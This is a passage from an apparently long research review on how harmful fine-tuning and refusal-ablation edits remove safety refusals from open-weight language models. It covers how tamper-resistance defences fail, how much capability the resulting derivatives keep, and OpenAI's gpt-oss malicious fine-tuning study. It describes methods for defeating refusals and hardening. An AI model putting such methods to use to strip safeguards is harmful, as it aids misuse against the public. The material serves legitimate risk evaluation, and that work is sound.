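Hossain and colleagues imposed the cap because the search produced misleading winners without it. In the most harmful-looking trial of full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Retained capability was 0.31, and guessing could account for about half of that. The researchers consider such a model unlikely to give a realistic attacker much practical help, even if it never refuses. To check whether badly formatted answers explained the low scores, they had a language model regrade the replies. The new grades matched the automatic ones 98.4% of the time.

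Trials with the same model and the same kind of training differed only in their settings, so the settings alone can decide whether a derivative keeps its abilities. The main results show that someone who runs dozens of trials and tests each result can find a version that loses no more than 10% of its capability. Because the researchers discarded every trial with a larger loss, these results can't show how often such losses occur. There was also some trade-off between compliance and capability, since harm scores rose further when the researchers raised the limit to 20%, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

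The cap on how far a model's MMLU-Pro score may fall is less exact than it looks, because the team used a sample of only 560 questions. For a score of 59%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the cap allows a fall of about 6. For a model that starts at 20%, the cap allows a fall of only 2 points, about the same as the standard error.

### What the MMLU-Pro cap leaves out

The cap protects general ability only if MMLU-Pro is a good proxy for it. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 combinations of a model and a kind of tampering. The MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% in 28 of them. In 79% to 89% of those 28, depending on the test, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10%. Scores on LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro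 scores.

This check shows that when MMLU-Pro falls, other abilities usually fall too. The cap relies on the converse, that a model with a steady MMLU-Pro score has not lost much elsewhere. That assumption failed for the large Qwen model that lost multilingual ability after legal training. The lack of correlation with LAB-Bench is a particular problem for estimates of biological risk, because a derivative may lose research skills while staying within the cap or keep them while exceeding it.

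Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack, and found that larger models can become just as compliant. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT harm score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Of the two larger models, only Qwen3-32B was tested with a second kind, and it scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers reported only harm scores for the larger models, so the results do not show how much capability those models kept.

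A harm score captures some differences in ability. After harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. But StrongREJECT's requests are too easy to show whether the 70-billion-weight model kept its most advanced abilities.

### Knowledge and written answers

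Someone who wants help from a model usually needs it to write an answer, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested both written and multiple-choice answers from Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and ran similar tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

The researchers tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers recorded which of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability. This let them score even a model that would have refused to answer, and so compare it fairly with its refusal-removed version.

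Retraining had no significant effect on these scores. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and the retrained versions scored about the same as the originals. Compliance with openly dangerous requests rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% after retraining.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. If a model is 85% accurate and its compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the estimate rises from about 0.04 to 0.81. They found that the gap between the released version and the version with refusals removed widened with model size, because larger models know more and retraining leaves most of that knowledge in place.

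The quality of written answers fell more. Another language model graded the replies to 100 harmless trivia questions, and the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models. The drop was smaller for larger models. Refusal ablation barely changed the quality of the replies.

The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuned models still had the knowledge but used it less well in writing. Multiplying accuracy by compliance doesn't capture that loss. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may overstate the danger if models are less able to answer dangerous questions than the harmless WMDP questions suggest. There is therefore some support for lowering the estimate to account for poorer writing, mainly for smaller models. The evidence for the largest models is limited, partly because the team had to retrain the 405-billion-weight Llama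 as a compressed copy with separate code.

### Incoherent answers that count as harmful

Some graders count nonsense as harmful, which makes damaged models look more dangerous than they are. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Two of the tasks required only the letter of an option or a true-or-false answer. Models trained on these tasks often answered the unsafe requests the same way, for instance with a single letter.

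Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. It flagged 27.0% of replies from the original Qwen3-4B and 48.7% of replies from the version that did best on the science test after training on multiple-choice science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that in such cases the grader misclassifies a lack of capability as a lack of safety. They recommend always measuring perplexity as well, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model. High perplexity can reveal incoherent replies, and for Qwen3-4B the share of flagged replies rose with perplexity.

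The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

StrongREJECT should be less vulnerable to one-letter replies, because a single letter is neither specific nor convincing. But an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong, which may be how badly damaged models scored so high in TamperBench's uncapped search. Across the tampered models there, changes in StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of only −0.39, so one score can't be inferred from the other. Evaluators need to measure harm and capability on the same derivative, because combining scores from different derivatives could describe a model that nobody has managed to make.

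### Defences that turn capability loss into a deterrent

If harmful fine-tuning sometimes ruins a model by accident, a developer could try to build models that it always ruins. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), aiming for models that stay useful for their intended tasks but are hard to adapt to harmful ones. They tested a first method against one narrow misuse, the extraction of demographic information with a language model.

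Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a version for general language models, called SEAM. Let a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by −ηa, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

change in harmless loss ≈ −η(a·b)

Before release, SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of its losses on harmful and harmless answers point in opposing directions. A training step that improves the model's harmful answers then worsens its harmless ones. If both gradients have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions, a step size of 0.1 raises the harmless loss by about 0.1. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that their models stayed almost harmless under light attacks and collapsed under heavy ones. The gradients are not guaranteed to stay opposed as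 an attacker's training moves the model further from the released weights.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler method, Self-Degraded Defense. They train the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning then has to make this fluent text less likely, which should also damage the model's ability to write useful answers to other requests.

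In tests on Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters, none of the protected model's replies received the highest harm rating after small attacks, while up to about 80% of the unprotected model's did. Replies with lower ratings could still contain something harmful. Harmful fine-tuning cut the protected model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly to 49.1%.

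TamperBench found the defence much less effective. Hossain and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and ran their usual search over attack settings. Average harm scores after malicious tampering were within 0.04 of those for the undefended models, even though the 10% cap excluded any version that had collapsed. When they repeated some of the original tests, the defence did protect against the smallest attack, and MMLU-Pro scores were lower after larger ones. The defence can damage a model when an attacker uses unsuitable settings, but it barely hinders an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best result.

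In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, in 72 runs. Two of the defences, SDD and CTRAP, are meant to make the model collapse. The other four, including Vaccine and VAA, are meant to stop it from learning harmful answers. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT.

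Capability changed in very different ways. In these four runs at the highest learning rate, capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests:

| Defence and model | Harm score at end | Capability at release | Capability at end | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 | 1.19 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.87 |
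| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 | 0.56 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.89 |

The CTRAP defense reduced the capability of the attacker's model somewhat, but the model was still far from useless. VAA did more damage to Qwen3, whose harm score also ended below its peak of 0.363. On Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models' final harm scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and measured capability with 600 questions, so small differences mean little. Their results still give developers no good reason to assume that a released model will become useless when someone retrains it for misuse.

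### What the defences themselves cost

A defence can also reduce a model's abilities before anyone attacks it. VAA kept Zephyr's harm score low, but the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. Users with harmless purposes would therefore get a model that scores about a third lower.

Hossain and colleagues found larger losses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45% on MMLU-Pro, while a published version hardened with the TAR defence scored 18%. Part of the gap arose because the hardened model often failed to give the letter of its answer, but regrading raised its score only to 24%. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the scores of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet harmful tampering still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

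Some of these losses came from the training used to apply a defence rather than from the defence's central idea. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL caused a similar collapse. Better settings could also reduce the losses. With the defence Booster, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score fell by 8 points instead of 14. The improved settings sometimes helped against a deliberately weakened attack, but neither of the two tuned defences withstood a full-strength one.

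Safeguards meant for cooperative users can also reduce a model's capability. SafeLoRA adjusts a finished LoRA derivative to preserve its parent's safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on science questions, the best accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%, though it raised accuracy for some Qwen models. A malicious user would have no reason to apply SafeLoRA.

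A defence can itself lower a model's capability, which makes retained capability harder to calculate. TamperBench's cap is relative to the model's score before tampering, so the TAR version of Llama, which started at 18%, could meet it with a score of just over 16%. Measured against the original Llama's 45%, its retained capability would be only about 0.36. Such a low score would limit an attacker only if the hardened version were the only one available, but Meta had already released the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an attacker can start from that instead.

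## What editing refusals out of the weights costs

Refusal ablation stops refusals without further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusals in chat models to one direction in their internal activity, which is one combination of the thousands of numbers that represent a text inside the network. Suppressing only this direction might leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, because most tasks should make little use of it and the model has no training examples to imitate.

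Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that ablation barely changed the quality of answers to trivia questions fits this picture. On harder tests the results conflict.

### Small losses on short answers

Some of the best evidence that the edit does little harm comes from a paper on another subject. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied whether models can recognise a reply whose opening words an attacker had forced on them. As part of that work they ablated refusals in six models and compared MMLU scores, in per cent, before and after:

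| Model | Parent | Edited | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | 0.97 |

The largest loss was 2.1 points, or 2.8% of the parent model's score. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that loss could be due to chance. The average change across the six models was −0.1 points.

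The models had to answer within four tokens, which left no room for reasoning, so the test mainly measured whether an edited model could still recall a fact and pick the matching letter. The format may also have understated the parent models' knowledge, since Qwen3-14B scored below the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Larger losses on reasoning tests

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) edited four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Three, including Qwen3-8B, had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

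The researchers used three tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school pupils; GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions; and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the parent model's score, so retained capability was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95.

The edit also removed refusals less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. On requests that all four parent models refused, the edited models' average StrongREJECT scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.89. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

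Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. In the first, it gained 0.7 points on MMLU. In the second, scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons and rose in the other two, so Qwen3-8B must have lost ground on at least one of the three reasoning tests. The two teams used different edits as well as different tests, and either could explain the contrast.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, avoids this problem by giving the same edited models tests of both kinds, with GSM8K as the one that requires reasoning in several steps. Young edited each of three chat models in three different ways, with these scores in per cent:

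| Model | Test | Parent | Lowest after editing | Highest after editing | Lowest retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | MMLU | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek 7B | HellaSwag | 77.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 44.6 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 48.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 0.98 |
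| Yi-1.5 9B | MMLU | 68.0 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 0.98 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | HellaSwag | 78.6 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 0.98 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | GSM8K | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 0.73 |

Large losses appeared only in mathematics, and most of the edits did not cause one. No edit lowered a score on MMLU or HellaSwag by more than 1.6 points. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, one edit lowered Yi's score by 18.8 points, while the other two left it at 70.5% and 72.4%, close to its original score. Mistral lost less than a point with each edit.

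Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal mechanisms. If so, all three edits should have hurt Yi's arithmetic, unless two of them removed fewer refusals. They may have, but the study reports refusal counts only for the kind of edit that damaged arithmetic. Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests after that edit.

### How long solutions magnify small errors

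Most tests require both recall and reasoning, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places them on a continuum for that reason. The length of the answer is easier to pin down, and it matters a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of a task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then

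chance of completing t steps = pᵗ

and the length at which the success rate falls to s is ln(s)/ln(p).

Suppose a parent model gets 99% of steps right and the edited model gets 98%. On a test with one step per question, retained capability is 0.99, and the one-point loss is smaller than the standard error of the MMLU scores above. On a task that requires 100 correct steps, the parent succeeds 37% of the time and the edited model 13%, so retained capability is 0.36. The longest task that the model completes at least half the time shrinks from about 69 steps to 34.

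If a solution takes 50 steps, a fall of only 0.7% in the success rate of each step is enough to lower the final score by 30%. Damage this slight could therefore go unnoticed in four-token answers but be obvious in a mathematics competition.

Compounding explains Yi's loss on GSM8K less well, because the problems take only two to eight steps. For compounding alone to cut Yi's score from 70.9% to 52.1%, the edit would have to lower the success rate of each step by about 4% if every problem took eight steps, and by 14% if every problem took two. Yi's score on MMLU fell by 2.3%, or 3.6% after a correction for guessing, so the edit probably did some extra damage to arithmetic or to written solutions.

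Real models also depart from the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the context, so damage would grow faster than pᵗ predicts.

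Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues edited all reason before answering, so errors may compound less in them if the edit preserves this resistance, but neither study tested whether it does.

A model can also fail by reasoning at length without ever reaching an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues set a length limit and measured the share of chains of thought that did not finish within it. For gpt-oss-20b, that share rose from 2.4% to 4.1% under the version of the edit used for the benchmarks, and to 39.9% under another version. Some chains looped endlessly and others turned into gibberish. The prompts were harmful requests, so the rates on mathematics problems could differ.

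Results are less uniform for agents, which perform tasks by taking many actions with software tools. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), the effect of removing refusals varied by model family, and one edited Llama model failed to follow the format for calling its tools.

### Which parts of the model the edit disturbs

A second explanation for the contrast is that short answers and written solutions depend on different layers of the network. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B affected their MMLU scores. When the option the model gave the highest probability was scored as its answer, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the model had to write out its answer to the same questions, removing middle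 and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

Removing middle or late layers hardly changed HellaSwag scores, but GSM8K scores were very sensitive to it. Removing any one of several layers from Qwen3-8B could lower its GSM8K score by 50 points or more. Disabling one attention head, a small unit within a layer, lowered the score by about 60 points.

If written reasoning depends on so few components, a refusal edit that reaches layers throughout the network could damage one of them by accident. This would explain why one edit damaged Yi's arithmetic while two others left it intact. The evidence is indirect, though, because deleting a whole layer is much cruder than suppressing one direction, and Young did not trace Yi's loss to particular components.

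### Strength of the edit and sampling error

The two conflicting studies may also have used edits of different strengths. Nguyen and colleagues considered only edits that kept the model's outputs close to the parent's. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for edits that most increased compliance with harmful requests, and required only that most replies stay coherent and complete. The second group's edits could therefore have been stronger, which may account for some of the loss on reasoning tests.

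An edit that changes a model's outputs more does not necessarily remove more refusals. Among eight models that Young edited with one method, those whose outputs shifted more also tended to keep more refusals (correlation 0.87). Qwen2.5-7B's outputs shifted most, and it still refused 42 of 100 harmful requests.

Chance plays a large part in AIME results because each year's test has only 30 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. On the 2024 questions, scores varied by up to 15% between runs that differed only in their random seed. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 50 runs per model on the 2025 questions and warns that even two sets of five runs can differ. A fall from 50% to 35% would be a 30% loss of capability, but in a single run it is a difference of four or five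 questions.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall pattern. If the edits had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, they would fall in 10 or more of the 12 comparisons about 2% of the time. This figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but the three tests of each model share one edit. The choice of questions can't explain Yi's loss of 18.8 points either, since the 95% margin of error on those scores is below 3 points.

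Most likely, ablation often does slight damage that adds up over long solutions, and an occasional edit seriously damages particular skills. To settle this, researchers would need to give the same edited reasoning models short and long tests, repeat the edits several times, and report how many refusals remain each time.

### Caps on output drift

People who make these edits often accept only versions whose outputs stay close to the parent model's, as measured by KL divergence. They usually compute it only for the first token of the reply and average it over a set of harmless prompts. That takes little compute, and a low value can look like proof that the model has kept its abilities.

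The cap on divergence provides only a narrow guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, with a divergence of D, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(D/2), or about 0.22 at the cap of 0.1. If a multiple-choice test uses prompts like those measured and takes a single token as the answer, the average probability of the correct letter could still fall by up to 22 percentage points. The cap doesn't limit drift later in the reply, where a long calculation would go wrong.

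In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied a cap of 0.1 to 42 edited versions of ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. Each version's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding changed by somewhere between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9, so most versions kept nearly all of the measured ability.

The first-token figure did not show which models had lost more ability. Across 56 edited models, including some made for further comparisons, its correlation with the change in ability was −0.03. All of these models were under the cap, so the result does not show whether a much higher figure would indicate a loss. Drift over whole answers tracked the change more closely, with a correlation of −0.48, but left most of the variation unexplained.

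One edit of Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average, although its first-token divergence was only 0.061. It lost 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 53.0 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The damage did show in drift over whole answers. At each token of the parent's own answers, the edited model typically gave the parent's choice about 12% less probability than the parent did. The difference was under 1% for a closely related edit of the same model, which lost at most 4.2 points.

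The 2025 comparison, without a cap, also suggests that first-token divergence is a poor guide to lost ability. Under the edit that damaged Yi, Mistral's divergence was higher than Yi's (0.317 against 0.248), yet Mistral lost only 0.2 points on GSM8K. DeepSeek's divergence was 0.043, but it lost 4.5 points. An evaluator therefore has to test an edited model's abilities directly, with tasks that require long answers.

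Results also vary between attempts. When Young repeated ten edits of two small models with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests that the models refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The study measured ability only on single runs, as the 2025 comparison did, so how much the loss of ability varies is unknown. If it varies as much as refusals do, repeated attempts could avoid a damaged version like Yi's, as they did for fine-tuning in TamperBench.

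### Changes in judgement

An edited model can keep its test scores and still behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their edited versions predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The four models made 21,600 predictions from the same evidence, and none of them refused.

After editing, Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Both edited models still followed the required answer format, but Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its prediction in 85% of answers, down from 95%.

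These shifts show that the edit affects more than refusals, though they are not losses of ability in the usual sense, because none of the models could predict the market before the edit. A bias towards optimism could lead a model to worse decisions in tasks where it has to weigh evidence, and tests of factual recall would not reveal that bias.

An outdated file for formatting prompts can also create false losses and gains. The edited Gemma came with one, which garbled the instructions the model received. Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the parent model's file, so the two versions differed only in their weights.

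## What training for a dangerous field gains and loses

Removing refusals makes a model answer requests in a dangerous field but adds no knowledge of that field. Someone who needs more than the parent model can provide must also train the model in the field, and that training can damage ability as well as add it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists optimising a model for harmful applications separately from undoing its safety training.

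A fine-tuned model can score higher than its parent on a test of dangerous knowledge because it knows more or because it refuses fewer questions. Suppose the parent refuses 90% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, for a score of 6%. A derivative that knows exactly as much but never refuses would score 60%, ten times higher, without having learned anything. To separate the two effects, evaluators have to test a version that has only lost its refusals and then a version that has also had the extra training.

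### The set-up of OpenAI's study

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion weights. They trained it to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. Most of the training was reinforcement learning, on the systems OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

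The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. Such an adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on a broad range of tasks, the researchers expected further training to improve particular skills but not to change general ability dramatically.

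The first stage ended refusals without lowering GPQA scores, and it needed only mild tuning of the training settings. The resulting version was the baseline for everything that followed.

### Biology: mostly willingness and web access

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. One asks multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Another, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers to openly harmful questions. ProtocolQA asks the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished protocols from scientists with doctorates. The scores, in per cent, were:

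| Version of gpt-oss | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained for release | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

On Gryphon Free Response, the score rose from 0.0 to 71.5. Ending refusals accounted for 62.5 of those points, browsing for 4.4, and the biology training for 4.6. On the tacit knowledge test, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training only 0.3. The biology training added less than 5 points even on Gryphon Free Response and ProtocolQA, where it helped most.

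Removing refusals seems to have reduced capability on ProtocolQA, where the score fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, a retained capability of 0.85. But some of the study's confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, and scores on the other two tests that the parent model had been willing to answer changed by a point or less. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so its small gains are weak evidence too.

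Specialists provided a rough standard for all four tests. For TroubleshootingBench, 12 scientists with doctorates answered the questions. Specialists' estimated score on Gryphon Free Response was about 20%, far below the fine-tuned model's. On ProtocolQA, a strong expert scored 54%, nearly twice the model's 28.2%, even though the researchers had aimed some of the model's training at that skill. Experts' consensus answers on the tacit knowledge test were right 80% of the time. The model was therefore better at writing about the subject than at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

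SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, supplied four further tests. The fine-tuned model averaged about 47% on them, with or without the extra biology training. Letting several copies of the model vote on each multiple-choice answer did not help either.

### Comparison with other models

To judge marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared their model with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that no longer refused requests and could browse the web, to approximate what an adversary might get from a closed model by tricking it.

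Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored within about a point of o3 on tacit knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, but well below it on ProtocolQA (28.2% against 39.2%) and TroubleshootingBench (25.7% against 32.2%). It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but seldom by much. On Gryphon Free Response it scored 71.5%, while the others ranged from 66.6% to 76.8%. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where the others scored 16.7% to 18.4%. It had already led on that test before any malicious fine-tuning.

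The comparison was uneven because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, though they did use a commercial research product, apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to estimate the effect of browsing. The rivals' scores therefore understate what a determined adversary could do with them. This error is cautious for OpenAI's question, since it exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, but it also understates how dangerous open-weight models were as a group.

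OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the fine-tuned models to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

The cybersecurity run used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into deliberately weak software to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 of them and held back a set of professional difficulty for testing. The model's scores on that set rose slightly, but stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

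The researchers also tested models on five small simulated networks, where an agent has to link several steps to reach a goal. Four of the five were supposed to be easy. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

The changes that had raised the biology scores could do little here. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so training it not to refuse could not improve its scores. Web browsing rarely helped, since the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%.

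Most of the failures reflected weaknesses in general agentic skill, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, and had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misjudged how long its tools would run and wasted time on slow commands. It also made mistakes in calling tools, ignored hints, and dropped promising approaches too early or guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in agentic skill, and the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred specialised puzzles added little.

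They tried other ways of getting more out of the model, including imitation of a stronger model's successful attempts. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far sheer repetition could make up for lack of skill, using

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A model with p = 5% would then succeed at least once in 12 attempts 46% of the time. If α is 0.5, the figure is only 16%. From their own data, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for somebody working unobserved on a private copy of a program, but so many failures would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live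 system.

### When general skill is the bottleneck

A toy calculation shows why these failures matter for the capability discount. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only if it knows the right approach, which has probability f, and then carries it out properly, which has probability g. Its chance of success is f × g.

Suppose the law firm wants an agent that drafts a contract, checks it against the client's files and submits it through an online system. If f is 0.90 and g is 0.20, the agent succeeds 18% of the time. Perfect legal knowledge would raise that only to 20%. If the legal training also made the agent 15% worse at carrying out long tasks, g would fall to 0.17, and the agent would succeed less often than before, even with perfect legal knowledge.

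If the values are swapped, so that f = 0.20 and g = 0.90, the agent still starts at 18%. Legal training that doubles f now raises success to 36%, and the same 15% loss in g lowers that to about 31%, so the training would be worthwhile despite the forgetting.

In late 2025, a person who fine-tuned gpt-oss narrowly for cybersecurity had little to gain and could have lost some of the general skill that the model already lacked. Since agents take many steps, a small loss on each step would also have compounded, as it does in long mathematical solutions. In biology, the effect depends on the task. Long written answers depend mainly on knowledge and a lack of refusals, so weaker agentic skill would hardly matter, while troubleshooting an experiment requires more careful reasoning.

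OpenAI's results don't show that forgetting hurt the cybersecurity model. Its score did not fall, and Wallace and colleagues say their training largely preserved the model's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting than imitation, and they had the expertise to notice and fix a bad run. A less skilled team might well suffer a loss. The study is good evidence about where such a loss would matter, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

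### How far the result still holds

The researchers give several reasons why they may not have found the model's real limits. Their training dataset was small and covered the fields unevenly, and the tools around the model were basic. They did not try further pre-training on biology texts, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the tasks that would delay an attacker.

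Other work has found larger effects. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made open-weight models more useful in a hazardous field of science. OpenAI's small gains in biology therefore do not establish an upper limit for other models or kinds of training.

Open-weight models have also improved a great deal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the larger gpt-oss model scored 19.0% with tools. A year later GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 62.5%. The companies tested under different conditions, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

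### GLM-5.3: broader training, larger gains

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as its predecessor GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from later training. It is therefore a natural comparison for OpenAI's cybersecurity run, although the people doing the training were the model's own developers. The last column of the table treats GLM-5.2 as the parent:

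| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | New score divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
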